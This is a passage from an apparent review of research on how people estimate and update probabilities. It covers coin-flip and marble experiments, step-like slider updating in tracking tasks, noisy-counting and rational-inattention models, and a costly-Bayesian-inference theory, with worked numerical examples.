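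Someone who neglected sample size and answered 0.70 in both rows would overreact to the short sequence and underreact to the long one. The subjects of Prat-Carrabin and Woodford showed the opposite pattern, changing their estimates more with the length of the sequence than the benchmark does. If a short sequence counts as weak evidence and a long one as strong, their errors are also the opposite of those in the experiments with weak and strong signals.

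### Why a different prior does not help

One possible explanation is that people update correctly but start from the wrong prior, such as an expectation that most coins are nearly fair.

The effect of such a prior is easy to calculate if it belongs to the beta family, the standard family of priors for this problem, and is symmetric around 0.5. It then acts like k extra flips, half of them heads:

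estimate = 0.5 + (h − n/2) / (n + k)

The uniform prior has k = 2. At every sequence length, a larger k gives an estimate closer to 0.5 than the benchmark and a smaller k gives one further away, though the difference shrinks as n grows. The hypothetical subject's first answer, 0.625, fits k = 4. With that prior, she should answer 0.708 after 15 heads in 20, which is below the benchmark of 0.727, but she answers 0.75, which is above it.

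A more unusual prior can produce a reversal for some sequences. Suppose a person thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a coin is fair, a 10 percent chance that it lands heads 90 percent of the time, and a 10 percent chance that it lands heads 10 percent of the time. After a single head she estimates 0.56, against a benchmark of 0.67. After 15 heads in 18 she estimates 0.85, against 0.80. But after 12 heads in 18 she estimates 0.50, against 0.65. Such a prior would be easy to detect, because her estimates would jump between the few values she considers possible.

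To reject every prior at once, a researcher needs a property that all Bayesian estimates share. One such property, also used in the test of betting and option prices, is that a Bayesian's next estimate must on average equal her present one. With k = 4 and 3 heads in 4 flips, her estimate is 0.625, which is also her probability that the next flip lands heads. Her estimate will rise to 0.667 after a head or fall to 0.556 after a tail, so its expected value is 0.625 × 0.667 + 0.375 × 0.556 = 0.625.

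This property puts a strict limit on how quickly her estimates can lose their sensitivity. Suppose that at every length her estimate is a straight-line function of the number of heads:

estimate = 0.5 + (h − n/2) / D

Here D measures how insensitive she is to a surplus of heads, and it may change with n in any way. Let s be the amount by which her present estimate exceeds 0.5, so that h − n/2 equals s × D. She expects the next flip to raise h − n/2 by s on average, because a head raises it by 0.5 and a tail lowers it by 0.5. Her expected next estimate is therefore 0.5 + s(D + 1)/D′, where D′ is the new value of D. This equals her present estimate only if D′ = D + 1.

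So D must rise by exactly 1 with each flip, whatever the prior. The hypothetical subject's D rises by only 12 over 16 flips, from 8 after 4 flips to 20 after 20, which no prior can justify. For estimates of this form, a Bayesian who underreacts at one length must underreact at all of them.

Prat-Carrabin and Woodford's rejection goes beyond straight-line estimates. In *Imprecise Probabilistic Inference from Sequential Data*, a shorter conference paper from 2022, they tested and rejected the idea that people update correctly from an incorrect prior. They also found that the estimates violate properties that hold for any Bayesian observer.

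### Errors that carry over to the next estimate

People who see the same evidence twice rarely give the same answer. The simplest explanation is that they have an exact belief but report it carelessly, for example by pressing a button one time too many. Another is that the belief itself is inexact.

The two explanations make different predictions about the next answer. Suppose a subject sees 6 heads in 10 flips, for which the benchmark is 0.583, and says 0.65. The next flip is heads, which raises the benchmark to 0.615. If she only misreported her belief the first time, the error doesn't carry over, and her next answer should be 0.615 on average. If she really believed 0.65, and gives that belief the weight a Bayesian would after ten flips, she updates to 0.677. Most of the error remains, and more than half will be left after nine more flips.

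Errors should be correlated from one estimate to the next if they come from people's beliefs, but not if they are slips in reporting. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford found that successive estimates were correlated. They concluded that the variability comes largely from imprecise mental representations of the problem, and that this noise carries over from one belief to the next.

The inference is reasonable, though errors in successive estimates can be correlated for other reasons. A subject who habitually answers a little high will be too high on successive estimates even if her beliefs contain no random error, so each estimate has to be compared with her own average answer to the same evidence. Reluctance to change an answer would also carry errors forward. In the experiment with coloured rings by Khaw and colleagues, for instance, subjects left the slider alone after most draws, so an old error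 could stay on the screen even if the underlying belief had changed. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford also treat reporting as inexact, and part of their account is that people save effort by controlling their responses less precisely.

### A Bayesian with an imprecise memory

If the noise is in the belief, people might be good Bayesians who remember the outcomes imprecisely, know that their memory is imprecise, and make the best possible use of what they remember.

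In *Lecture 2* of a course on cognitive imprecision, Woodford (2025) gives the standard version of this argument. It has the same form as Augenblick and colleagues' model of signal strength. The best estimate lies between the noisy memory and the average for similar problems, and a noisier memory gets less weight. If the sample proportion varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and memory adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight on the memory is 0.8. The average estimate for a sample with 80 percent heads is then 0.74. Models in which people judge a probability from a noisy sample of memories also predict that average estimates are pulled towards 0.5.

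Imprecise memory can explain underreaction after a few outcomes, but it has trouble explaining overreaction after many. Suppose a Bayesian knows the correct prior and how many flips she has seen, but remembers the outcomes imprecisely. Her best estimate is the average of the benchmark over all the samples that fit her memory. Averages vary less than the values that go into them, so across many sequences of the same length, her estimates move less than one for one with the benchmark on average. With a perfect memory she would match the benchmark, but she can't overreact on average.

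The same limit applies to a person for whom precise beliefs take effort. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* gives a formula that raises the Bayesian posterior to a power below 1. The formula has the same effect as a more confident prior when it is applied once to a whole sequence and a uniform prior. For example, a power of one half is equivalent to raising the uniform prior's k from 2 to 4.

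Imprecise memory for sequence length is harder to rule out as an explanation. Woodford notes that people tend to overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones, and do so more when their internal representation of the number is noisier. Suppose sequences in an experiment average 12 flips, and a person's impression of each length is pulled a quarter of the way towards that average. She treats 4 flips as 6 and 20 flips as 18. If she judges the surplus of heads over tails correctly and otherwise follows the benchmark formula, she gives exactly the hypothetical subject's answers, 0.625 after 3 heads in 4 flips and 0.75 after 15 in 20.

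The reversal alone therefore cannot rule out every Bayesian model with imprecise memory. The case against these models depends on Prat-Carrabin and Woodford's wider set of tests. Even when they allowed for imprecise representations and various incorrect beliefs at once, subjects' updates were inconsistent with Bayesian inference.

### Noisy counting

Prat-Carrabin and Woodford explain the estimates with a "noisy-counting" model, which reproduces the patterns they found. In this model, people keep an inexact count of what they have seen and need not maintain a full distribution of belief over every possible probability.

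For example, a person might keep one number in mind, the surplus of heads over tails. Each head raises this tally by 1 and each tail lowers it by 1, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. She never corrects the tally, and she converts it into a probability when asked.

Errors in the tally accumulate, but more slowly than the evidence. Their standard deviation is 1 after 4 flips and 2.2 after 20. If she converts the tally to a probability with the benchmark formula, the standard deviation of her estimates falls from 0.083 after 4 flips to 0.051 after 20. Two people who see the same sequence will therefore give different estimates, and so will one person who sees it twice. Since each error stays in the tally, the errors after 10 and after 11 flips have a correlation of 0.95, and much of the error in one estimate carries over to the next.

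Random errors alone do not easily produce the reversal from underreaction to overreaction. They average out, so with the right conversion a person's average estimates match the benchmark at every length. Missing some flips does not produce the reversal either, because a person who counts each flip with probability one half, whether heads or tails, behaves much like someone with a more confident prior and underreacts at every length. The reversal requires a conversion that loses sensitivity too slowly as flips accumulate, and a blurred sense of the sequence's length can cause this slow loss.

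If people switch from underreaction to overreaction because they perceive sequence length imprecisely, the switch should come near the typical length in the experiment. An experimenter could test this by doubling the length of the sequences and seeing whether the switch moves. This explanation is weaker for very short sequences, because nearly anyone can count four flips exactly. Underreaction after so few outcomes probably reflects something besides a failure to count, such as a reluctance to commit to a number on slight evidence.

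The delta rule can also produce a reversal, so the pattern is weaker evidence for counting. With λ = 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0.5, the starting value keeps a weight of 0.66 after 4 outcomes, 0.12 after 20 and 0.015 after 40. The benchmark gives 0.5 weights of 0.33, 0.09 and 0.05. Averaged over the possible orders of the outcomes, the delta rule underreacts up to about 23 outcomes and overreacts slightly after that. The two accounts differ on order, because the delta rule gives recent outcomes more weight than old ones, while a tally without forgetting weights them equally.

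### How much inattention costs

Prat-Carrabin and Woodford emphasise that their subjects performed reasonably well while minimising the amount of information they attended to. This is possible partly because even the benchmark misses the true probability by a fair amount after only a few flips. With a uniform prior, its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.167 after 4 flips and 0.087 after 20.

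| | After 4 flips | After 20 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian benchmark | 0.167 | 0.087 |
| Hypothetical subject's bias | 0.177 | 0.091 |
| The same bias plus random scatter of 0.05 | 0.184 | 0.104 |

The bias raises the typical error by about 5 or 6 percent. Adding scatter of 0.05 brings the total increase to 10 percent after 4 flips and 20 percent after 20 flips. Paying close attention would therefore reduce a person's error very little after a short sequence and somewhat more after a long one.

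This reading is part of a wider research programme. *Imprecise Inference from Sequentially Presented Evidence*, a description of a grant to Woodford from ISERP, a research institute at Columbia University, sets out the hypothesis that behaviour is resource-rational, meaning that the brain allocates its limited processing resources to reach the best decisions it can.

People who estimate well with little attention may be saving effort, but people who try hard and can't keep an accurate count could produce the same estimates. Larger rewards for accuracy should give the first group a reason to try harder, while the second group is already at the limit of its ability. The grant description proposes six experiments that vary the prior and the rewards, which is the kind of manipulation needed to tell the two groups apart.

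### Marbles from a jar

Skowron, Kosciessa and colleagues (2025), in *Neural variability in the default mode network compresses with increasing belief precision*, independently measured the size of people's errors on a similar task. They asked 51 adults in Berlin to estimate the proportion of blue marbles in a jar of 100 red and blue ones. Participants saw five samples from each jar, for one second each. A sample held one, five or nine marbles, so the total for a jar could range from 5 to 45.

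After the fifth sample, participants had seven seconds to adjust a grid of 100 marbles until its mixture matched their estimate. The grid always started at 50 blue and 50 red. They did this for 18 jars, with blue shares from 0.10 to 0.91, in each of three blocks inside a brain scanner. They earned 10 euros an hour plus a performance bonus of up to 2 euros.

The median participant's typical error was 0.07, and individuals ranged from 0.01 to 0.20. Skowron and colleagues measured these errors from the proportion in the samples, not from the Bayesian benchmark. One of their main results is that errors were larger for jars further from an even mixture, growing on average by about 0.02 for every 0.1 by which a jar's share differed from one half. Some of that growth is correct behaviour, because the benchmark lies between the sample proportion and 0.5. For a jar with 25 marbles shown, correct behaviour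 accounts for about 0.007 of the 0.02.

To explain the rest, Skowron and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model in which each person had their own symmetric prior and some random error in their answers. The median prior acted like 4.9 extra marbles, compared with 2 for the uniform prior. The table shows the effect of the median prior on samples that are 80 percent blue.

| Marbles shown | Blue | Bayesian benchmark | With the median participant's prior |
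|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.714 | 0.652 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.778 | 0.751 |
| 45 | 36 | 0.787 | 0.771 |

By this account, people underreact most after a few marbles and gradually approach the benchmark without overshooting it. Priors differed greatly between people, and those whose priors pulled most strongly towards an even mixture made the largest errors. Differences in the prior and in random error together explained 79 percent of the differences in accuracy. Some of this fit was to be expected, because the researchers estimated the priors from the same answers.

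The experiment is a weak test of whether people overreact to long sequences. Skowron and colleagues allowed only priors at least as strong as the uniform one, so their best model could represent underreaction but not overreaction. The model did not fit a few people who made larger errors on even jars than on extreme ones. The grid may also have contributed to the apparent prior, because reporting 90 blue marbles took at least eight presses of a button that changed the mixture by five, and anyone who stopped early would end up too close to 50.

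Random error was considerable, with a fitted standard deviation of 0.10, or ten marbles on the grid. Participants gave only one estimate per jar, so it is not possible to test whether errors carry over from one estimate of a jar to the next, and the 0.10 combines noise in belief, reporting mistakes and anything else the model leaves out.

Skowron and colleagues compared this model with several others. In one, people used a uniform prior but gave larger samples too much or too little weight, and it fitted less well. A version of the delta rule fitted worst. It moved the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the proportion in each sample, so a single blue marble had as much influence as nine blue ones. The researchers infer that people keep track of their uncertainty and use it when they update. The comparison supports the idea that people take the number of marbles into account. But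 it is equally compatible with counting, because a person who remembered only the totals of red and blue would give the same estimates as the best-fitting model.

The scanner recorded how much each brain region's response varied across jars. In the regions that showed the effect, this variability fell by about 7 percent from the first sample to the fifth. Participants whose variability fell more also tended to make smaller errors, with a rank correlation of 0.61 after the researchers removed four outliers. Skowron and colleagues suggest that the drop reflects beliefs becoming more precise as evidence arrives. The correlation cannot establish this, because participants who paid closer attention might show both a larger drop and better estimates.

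## Tracking a probability that changes: estimates that move in steps

In the coin-flip and marble experiments, the hidden proportion stayed the same while people estimated it, but outside the laboratory probabilities can drift or jump. In G. H. Robinson's *Continuous estimation of a time-varying probability* (1964), people kept a running estimate of a probability that jumped from time to time. The psychologist Randy Gallistel and his colleagues revived the method in *The Perception of Probability* (2014), with 10 subjects who each saw 10,000 outcomes. Khaw and colleagues adapted Gallistel's task for their experiment with red and green rings. In all three experiments, people tracked the probability well on average, but they left each estimate unchanged for many outcomes and then moved it, sometimes slightly and sometimes a long way.

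### What an ideal observer would do

Someone who suspects that the box has changed has to decide how much weight to give earlier draws. In the ring task of Khaw and colleagues, the box had a 0.5 percent chance of being replaced at each draw. After each draw, an ideal observer updates her beliefs as she would for a fixed box, then moves 0.5 percent of her belief to the possibility that the next ring comes from a new box. Her estimate is therefore an average of the estimates she would make for each possible time of the last change, weighted by how probable that time is.

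Suppose a session opens with 20 draws that alternate between green and red, followed by a run of greens. The table compares four estimates of the share of green rings.

| Greens in a row | All draws count equally | Ideal observer | Delta rule, λ = 0.1 | Only the run counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The ideal observer's estimate lies between the extremes because she is unsure whether the box has changed. The odds of a change are about 0.4 to 1 after 10 green rings and about 1.6 to 1 after 15. Each green ring raises these odds, so her estimate rises a little.

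### Long holds, small moves and large jumps

Gallistel's subjects could click to one side of the slider to move it by exactly 0.1. They also had buttons for reporting that the box had changed and for withdrawing that report. Khaw and colleagues removed these features because they might encourage people to move the slider in jumps. Their subjects could only drag the slider, which moved almost continuously. They saw their estimate as a slider position, a number and a picture of 1,000 coloured rings. They drew the rings at their own pace and could adjust the slider whenever they liked.

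The average estimates were accurate in each experiment. Robinson found no significant bias at any probability, and Gallistel and colleagues found that the median estimate matched the true probability over the whole range. In the ring data, the middle half of the estimates included the true share at nearly every level.

The subjects' performance looks worse when measured by their scores. Under the payment rule of Khaw and colleagues, a person who left the slider at 0.5 for a whole session would earn 750 points, and one who always knew the hidden share would earn about 833 on average. All 11 subjects scored above 750 but below the Bayesian observer. At 2 cents a point, though, the difference between 750 and 833 points was worth only about $1.67 a session.

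The Bayesian estimate moves after every draw, but the subjects moved the slider on 8.8 percent of draws. Sometimes they left it in place for a single draw and sometimes for far longer, with no typical interval between moves. Most moves were small, but many were very large.

People also preferred round numbers, choosing multiples of 0.05 more often than other positions, although stopping the slider exactly there took extra care. One subject saw the same sequence of rings in two sessions. In one session the subject repeatedly moved the slider to 0.2 and 0.8, and in the other mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. Gallistel's data showed no such preference, perhaps because his subjects did not see their estimate as a number.

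Khaw and colleagues argue that these habits must come from limits on attention or memory, because the experiment did not penalise people for moving the slider. But moving it took time. Subjects took 1.4 seconds on average to request the next ring when they left the slider alone and 4.4 seconds when they moved it. At that pace, moving it on every draw would have lengthened the average session from 27 minutes to about 73, and even perfect Bayesian estimates would have earned subjects only about 40 cents more. Some of the extra time was presumably spent thinking, so these figures do not separate the effort of moving the slider from the effort of deciding.

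### Why simple updating rules fail

The delta rule, which moves the estimate a fixed fraction λ of the way towards each outcome, does not produce these steps. It changes the estimate after every draw instead of holding it steady, and no single outcome can move the estimate by more than λ. A larger λ would allow larger jumps but make the estimate erratic. With λ = 0.3, for example, the estimate would fluctuate around a constant share of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.19.

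Gallistel and colleagues rejected the idea that people update a private estimate after every draw but move the slider only when its distance from that estimate reaches a threshold. This model could not account for the combinations of hold lengths and step sizes they observed. In a simple version, where the private estimate follows a delta rule with λ = 0.1 and the person moves the slider once the gap reaches 0.1, every move would be between 0.1 and 0.2. Real subjects also make smaller and larger moves.

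Khaw and colleagues tested the idea by relating each decision to the gap between the slider and the Bayesian estimate. The curve that best described when people moved was

log odds of moving = −2.53 + 7.58 × gap²

This gives a 7 percent chance of moving the slider when it is in exactly the right place, 10 percent when the gap is 0.2, 35 percent when it is 0.5 and 91 percent when it is 0.8. People were more likely to move the slider the further off it was, but there was no gap size at which they suddenly began to move it. A model with sharp thresholds and random slips fitted best with thresholds at gaps of −0.64 and 0.77, which rarely occurred. After a penalty for its extra parameters, it fitted slightly worse than a model in which people moved the slider at random on 8.9 percent of draws.

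The new positions are also a problem for threshold models. If people wait because moving takes effort, they should go to the best position when they do move. Instead, the positions they chose were scattered widely around the Bayesian estimate.

### A record of change points

Gallistel and colleagues proposed that people's estimates are a by-product of how they summarise what they have seen. On this theory, people remember a sequence as a short list of change points, when the hidden share of greens seemed to change, and the proportion of greens between them. With a 0.5 percent chance of a change per draw, 1,000 draws contain about five changes, so a person could remember, for example, five positions and six proportions instead of 1,000 outcomes. The current estimate is the last proportion on the list.

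After each draw, the person first checks whether her estimate still fits. She compares it with the proportion of greens since the last change point on her list, and the evidence against her estimate is

n × [f × ln(f/p) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − f)/(1 − p))]

where n is the number of draws since that change point, f is the share of greens among them and p is her estimate. If the result is below a threshold, she does nothing. Gallistel and colleagues named the model after the saying "if it ain't broke, don't fix it".

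This test can produce both small and large steps because the evidence depends on the number of draws as well as the size of the error. If her estimate is 0.5, the evidence against it is 0.82 after 7 greens in 10 draws and 0.81 after 24 greens in 40. The same threshold can therefore lead her to move by about 0.2 after 10 draws or about 0.1 after 40. People sometimes make a small adjustment after leaving their estimate unchanged for more than 100 draws, which a fixed threshold on the size of the error cannot explain.

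When the estimate fails the test, she looks for the reason. The hidden share may have changed since the last change point, or her estimate may have been a little wrong from the start. She compares how probable the draws are under each possibility and allows for how rare changes are. In the example of 20 alternating draws followed by 15 greens, the draws are 106 times as likely if the share changed after the 20th draw as if it never changed. After allowing for the rarity of changes and the other possible dates, the odds are 1.6 to 1 in favour of a change. If she finds the odds high enough, she adds a change point to the list and uses only the draws after it, which puts her estimate at 0.94. She then acts as if the change had certainly happened, whereas the ideal observer averages over the possibilities and estimates 0.83.

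If the odds do not favour a new change, she reconsiders the latest change point on her list. Suppose she has recorded one after the 20th draw, and the 15 greens are followed by 20 draws that alternate again. The 55 draws are now only 1.1 times as likely with that change as without it, which is far too little to support a change when changes happen once in 200 draws. She deletes the change point and pools all 55 draws, which lowers her estimate from 0.70 to 0.63. If the odds still support the change point, she keeps it and recalculates the proportion since then.

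These second thoughts are the theory's most distinctive prediction, because a delta rule stores only the current estimate and so has no earlier judgement to revise. Gallistel's subjects did sometimes report a change and then withdraw the report after seeing more outcomes. Over the sessions, the number of changes they reported also moved towards the true number, as expected if people learn how often changes happen.

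In all these experiments, however, the hidden probability itself moved in steps, and people who know that it jumps have good reason to make their estimates jump too. Ricci and Gallistel (2017), in *Accurate step-hold tracking of smoothly varying periodic and aperiodic probability*, therefore let the probability change smoothly, in one condition rising and falling like a wave. Every subject's estimates still moved in steps. In the wave condition, which had only four subjects, people moved the slider about once every 12 draws, and their estimates differed from the true probability by 0.156 on average.

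The theory has more difficulty explaining the differences that Khaw and colleagues found between repeated sessions, because a person with fixed thresholds who sees the same rings twice should change their estimate at the same moments. The estimates also differed most when the Bayesian observer was least certain, so random variation seems to be part of the process, and the model would have to include it.

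### Inattentive adjustment

Khaw and colleagues start from this randomness. In their model, deciding when to move the slider and where to put it both require attention, which takes effort. With full attention, a person would move the slider to the best position at the best moment. With less attention, she makes both decisions partly at random, but she still makes the better choice more often, especially when much depends on it.

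The mathematics follows from a theory called rational inattention, due to the economist Christopher Sims, which measures attention by the amount of information a decision uses. The model gives the chance of moving as

log odds of moving = log odds of r + (expected gain from moving) / ψ₁

Here r is the chance of moving when there is nothing to gain, and ψ₁ is the cost of the attention that goes into the timing. The gain is in points and allows for the chance that the new position will be a poor one. With the estimates r = 0.112 and ψ₁ = 1.30, the model implies that a person moves 11 percent of the time when she expects to gain nothing, 21 percent when she expects to gain one point, and 56 percent when she expects to gain three. One point is a lot in this task, because an error of 0.2 loses 0.04 points a draw and so takes 25 draws to lose a point.

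For the new position, the probability of choosing a given point on the slider is proportional to

(intrinsic appeal of the position) × exp(expected points from it / ψ₂)

The estimate of ψ₂ was 0.67, about half of ψ₁. If a position lasts for the average hold of 11 draws, being off by 0.3 loses about one point, and people choose such a position about a fifth as often as the best one when both have the same intrinsic appeal. Large errors are therefore common. Intrinsic appeal represents tastes unrelated to accuracy, and its fitted values are higher for positions near 0 and 1 and for certain positions in between. This part of the model allows for a preference for round numbers but does not explain it.

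Khaw and colleagues compared their model with several that economists use for the timing of price changes, because shops also leave prices alone for long periods and then change them by small or large amounts. Their model fitted the timing of the slider moves best. On a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, it scored 332 points better than the curve based on the gap, and a difference of 10 counts as strong evidence. However, they did not fit Gallistel's model or compare theirs with any other model of where people put the slider.

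One estimate is odd if people leave the slider alone to save effort, because it implies that subjects enjoyed moving it, by the equivalent of about a third of a point per move. They often moved it even when, according to the model, doing so would lose them points on average. People may overrate their new estimates, and so move the slider to correct an error even when they are likely to make a new one.

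### Steps that depend on the experiment

Both theories treat steps as a general feature of how people track probabilities. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024) questioned this in *Further perceptions of probability* after finding few steps and poor accuracy in a pilot study. They then repeated the wave condition of Ricci and Gallistel as exactly as they could. Thirty people in Uppsala made 2,000 estimates each. The hidden share completed a cycle every 200 draws for one group, as in the original, and every 500 for the other.

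The average error was 0.328 for the short cycle and 0.252 for the long one, compared with the original 0.156. These estimates were very poor, since a slider left in the middle has an average error of about 0.32 when the hidden share swings through the full range from 0 to 1. On average, people held their estimates for many draws, but some updated almost continuously.

Forsgren and colleagues noticed that, unlike earlier experimenters, they had not told people that the probability could change. This could explain much of the failure to track it. Someone who believes that the box is fixed should give every draw the same weight, so her estimate will settle near the long-run average while the true share rises and falls around it. As this explanation predicts, some participants tracked the share closely at the start, then did worse and changed their estimates less often.

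A second experiment tested the effect of this information on 60 people, using the long cycle and paying them for accuracy. The researchers told half the participants that the contents of the box might change after each draw, quickly or slowly. They also varied how much effort it took to change an estimate. Some participants had to drag the slider and then click a button, as in the earlier studies. For the others, the slider followed the mouse, and a click recorded the estimate.

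| | Average error, not told | Average error, told | Draws between moves, not told | Draws between moves, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider follows the mouse | 0.284 | 0.258 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| Slider must be dragged | 0.314 | 0.160 | 39.6 | 10.1 |

Only the group that knew about the changes and had to drag the slider resembled the original subjects, who had an average error of 0.156 and moved the slider about once in 12 draws. People who had to drag the slider but did not know about the changes moved it only about once in 40 draws. People kept each estimate for fewer draws when the slider was easier to move, so the effort of moving it explains some of the unchanged estimates in the earlier data. But even the informed people whose slider followed the mouse kept an estimate for about five draws on average.

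It is less clear why informed people were much more accurate when moving took more effort. Forsgren and colleagues speculate that participants take the effort as a sign that the experimenter does not expect constant changes, and conclude that the hidden share must change fairly slowly. A more mundane possible explanation is that a slider that follows the mouse also records careless hand movements. The breakdown of the errors fits either explanation, since too few updates and slow reactions to change explained less than a third of the error in every group.

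Effort does not explain all the differences between people either. *How Do We Update Our Probability Estimates* (2024), a post from Britt Lab at the University of Waterloo, reports that some people update on nearly every trial and others rarely, even when updating takes much more effort and time. An earlier post from the lab, *Is Intermittent Updating of Probability Estimates Due to Motor Costs?* (2024), points out that students may care at least as much about finishing quickly as about being accurate.

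### Do beliefs move in steps too?

People may revise their belief even when they leave the slider where it is. An earlier paper, *Further perceptions of probability* (Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg, 2020), compared models that update after every outcome with models that update in steps. Judged by how probable each model made the recorded estimates, those that update after every outcome described people best across eight datasets from three laboratories. On this view, people revise a private estimate continuously, and a separate process determines when it is worth reporting. That process has to be more flexible than the simple fix to the delta rule described above, because a strict threshold for reporting would still rule out small moves.

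Gallistel's theory relies on the inference that if people's reported estimates move in steps, their mental estimates do too. The comparison weakens that inference, but it does not show that people use only a delta rule. In the 2024 experiment, among people who saw the same kind of wave, those who were told about the changes gave different estimates from those who were not, so beliefs about the process also matter. When Forsgren and colleagues asked participants afterwards to draw how the probability had moved, about 35 of the 60 drew something that went back and forth, although most got its height and timing wrong. A person who kept only a running estimate could not have drawn that. The researchers conclude that people both track outcomes one by one and form hypotheses about what generates them.

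In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* (2019), Elyse Norton and colleagues studied a similar problem without asking for probabilities. Their observers sorted tilted shapes into two categories whose probabilities jumped from time to time. When one category becomes more common, an observer should assign more ambiguous shapes to it, so her estimate can be inferred from the boundary she uses between the categories. In one version, observers set this boundary themselves.

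The researchers compared an ideal observer with simpler rules. One of the two best models combined an exponential average of recent outcomes, as in the delta rule, with a constant pull towards equal probabilities. The other was a flexible version of the ideal observer with mistaken beliefs about how the probabilities change. The first model updates after every outcome and does not need a record of change points. Forsgren and colleagues count this study among those that found no stepwise updating. The difference in tasks could explain this, because Norton's observers had to use their current estimate in every decision, while a person with a slider can leave an old answer on the screen.

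Norton's observers were also conservative, because the pull towards equal probabilities made their estimates too moderate. Differences between individuals explain why the average data from the ring task show no such conservatism.

### Accurate on average, biased one by one

In their 2021 reanalysis, Khaw and colleagues fitted the linear log-odds model to each of the 11 subjects. The pooled slope b, which would be 1 without distortion, was 0.985 across all draws and 1.155 across only the draws on which a subject moved the slider.

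The two figures differ because of the holds. Suppose a subject sets the slider at 0.6 when the Bayesian estimate is 0.6, and leaves it there while the Bayesian estimate climbs to 0.9. Counting every draw makes her look conservative, although she has not given a new answer. People show what they think on the draws when they move the slider, so Khaw and colleagues based their account of individuals on those draws. But these draws are not a random sample. If people tend to move the slider just after a striking run of one colour, the selected draws will come when they are most likely to overreact.

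The subjects' slopes ranged from 0.41 to 1.82. Only one was not significantly different from 1. Of the other ten subjects, five were conservative and five were repulsive. The table shows what the fitted values imply for the two most extreme subjects, including each one's constant tendency to answer too high or too low.

| Bayesian estimate | Most conservative subject (b = 0.41) | Most repulsive subject (b = 1.82) |
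|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

When each person had their own parameters, the average slope was 1.026, so the opposite biases nearly cancelled out. With only 11 people, this could be luck, and Khaw and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it would hold in another sample. The accuracy of the average is therefore weak evidence of any one person's accuracy.

Each person's slope and amount of random error were fairly stable across sessions. Both varied about twice as much between people as between one person's sessions, though for the slope this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The correlation between the first five sessions and the last five was 0.59 for the slope and 0.86 for random error. The tendency to answer too high or too low did not carry over from the first five sessions to the last five.

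Practice did not remove the biases. When the researchers divided the subjects into those with high and low slopes, neither group's average slope changed significantly over the ten sessions, or 10,000 draws. But the subjects had little feedback to learn from. They saw their score rise after each draw but never saw the true share, and a moderately biased estimate lowers the score so little that a person could hardly notice the loss among the random variation from individual rings. People might learn more if the experimenter revealed the true probability, but this experiment did not test this.

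Repulsive subjects took less time per draw (a correlation of −0.64). They also seemed to wait for fewer draws before moving the slider, though that relationship was not significant. Conservative subjects took the longest, so time pressure does not explain their caution. Khaw and colleagues suggest that conservative subjects may dislike giving extreme answers even after careful thought, while repulsive subjects revise quickly on little evidence.

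In the fitted delta rules, the fraction λ ranged from 0.03 to 0.17 across subjects and tended to be higher for those with steeper slopes. A person with a large λ relies on few outcomes, which are often lopsided, so her estimates are near 0 or 1 more often. A distorted version of the Bayesian estimate still described every subject better than the delta rule did. This does not conflict with the result of Forsgren and colleagues, because the Bayesian estimate also changes after every draw. The two groups disagree about the formula, but both sets of data are compatible with private beliefs that move continuously.

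Khaw and colleagues also considered an explanation from *Probability Theory Plus Noise* (Costello and Watts, 2018), in which random errors in estimating the share and in detecting a change produce opposite biases that cancel out. For many of the 11 subjects, the biases do not cancel out. Reacting strongly to apparent changes could by itself make a person's estimates too extreme, even if she estimates the share of a fixed box too cautiously. Separating the two skills would require testing the same people on boxes that change and on boxes they know are fixed.

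## A theory in which precise beliefs are costly

A person who gradually forgets old outcomes makes an avoidable error if the hidden probability never changes. In *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* (2021), Arthur Prat-Carrabin, Florent Meyniel, Misha Tsodyks and Rava Azeredo da Silveira proposed that this may still be the best a person can do. They assume that people would hold the exact Bayesian posterior if beliefs took no mental resources to hold. Because some beliefs take more resources than others, people settle for one that takes fewer but is still close to the posterior. The theory has two versions, which predict opposite biases: in one, precise beliefs take more resources, and in the other, beliefs that make the world seem unpredictable do.

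### The loss function

In this theory, a belief is a whole probability distribution over the possible values of p. After each outcome, the person adopts the belief Q that makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = D(Q, B) + λ × C(Q)

B is the belief that Bayes' rule would give if the person updated their previous belief on the new outcome. D measures how far Q is from B, and C is the cost of holding Q. The weight on this cost is λ ≥ 0, which is different from the fraction λ in the delta rule. When λ = 0, the person is a Bayesian.

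D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how different two probability distributions are:

D(Q, B) = average of log(Q/B), weighting each value of p by its probability under Q

The divergence is zero only when the two beliefs are identical. It is large when Q gives a lot of probability to values that B nearly rules out.

Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and Azeredo da Silveira (2024), in *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, regard the brain's way of inferring as an effective solution to this minimisation problem, not as a conscious, deliberate calculation.

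### When precision is costly

The precision cost is the negative of the entropy of Q, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is lowest for a uniform belief and higher for one concentrated around a single value. The four researchers suggest this cost may arise because a more precise representation needs more neurons or nerve impulses, and so more energy.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the mostly red urn at 0.9, and λ is 1. The table compares three beliefs, with the cost of an even split set to zero.

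| Belief in the mostly red urn | Divergence from the Bayesian belief | Cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 0.75 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.223 |
| 0.50 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |

A belief of 0.75 has the lowest loss of all possible beliefs. It corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, the square root of the Bayesian odds of 9 to 1.

The square root follows from the loss function. The divergence is the average of log Q − log B, and the precision cost is the average of log Q. With weight λ on the cost, the loss is the average of (1+λ) log Q − log B. Dividing by 1+λ does not change which belief is best, and it leaves the average of log Q − log B^(1/(1+λ)). Apart from a constant, this is the divergence between Q and a flattened version of B. A divergence is smallest when the two distributions match, so the best belief is

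Q ∝ B^(1/(1+λ))

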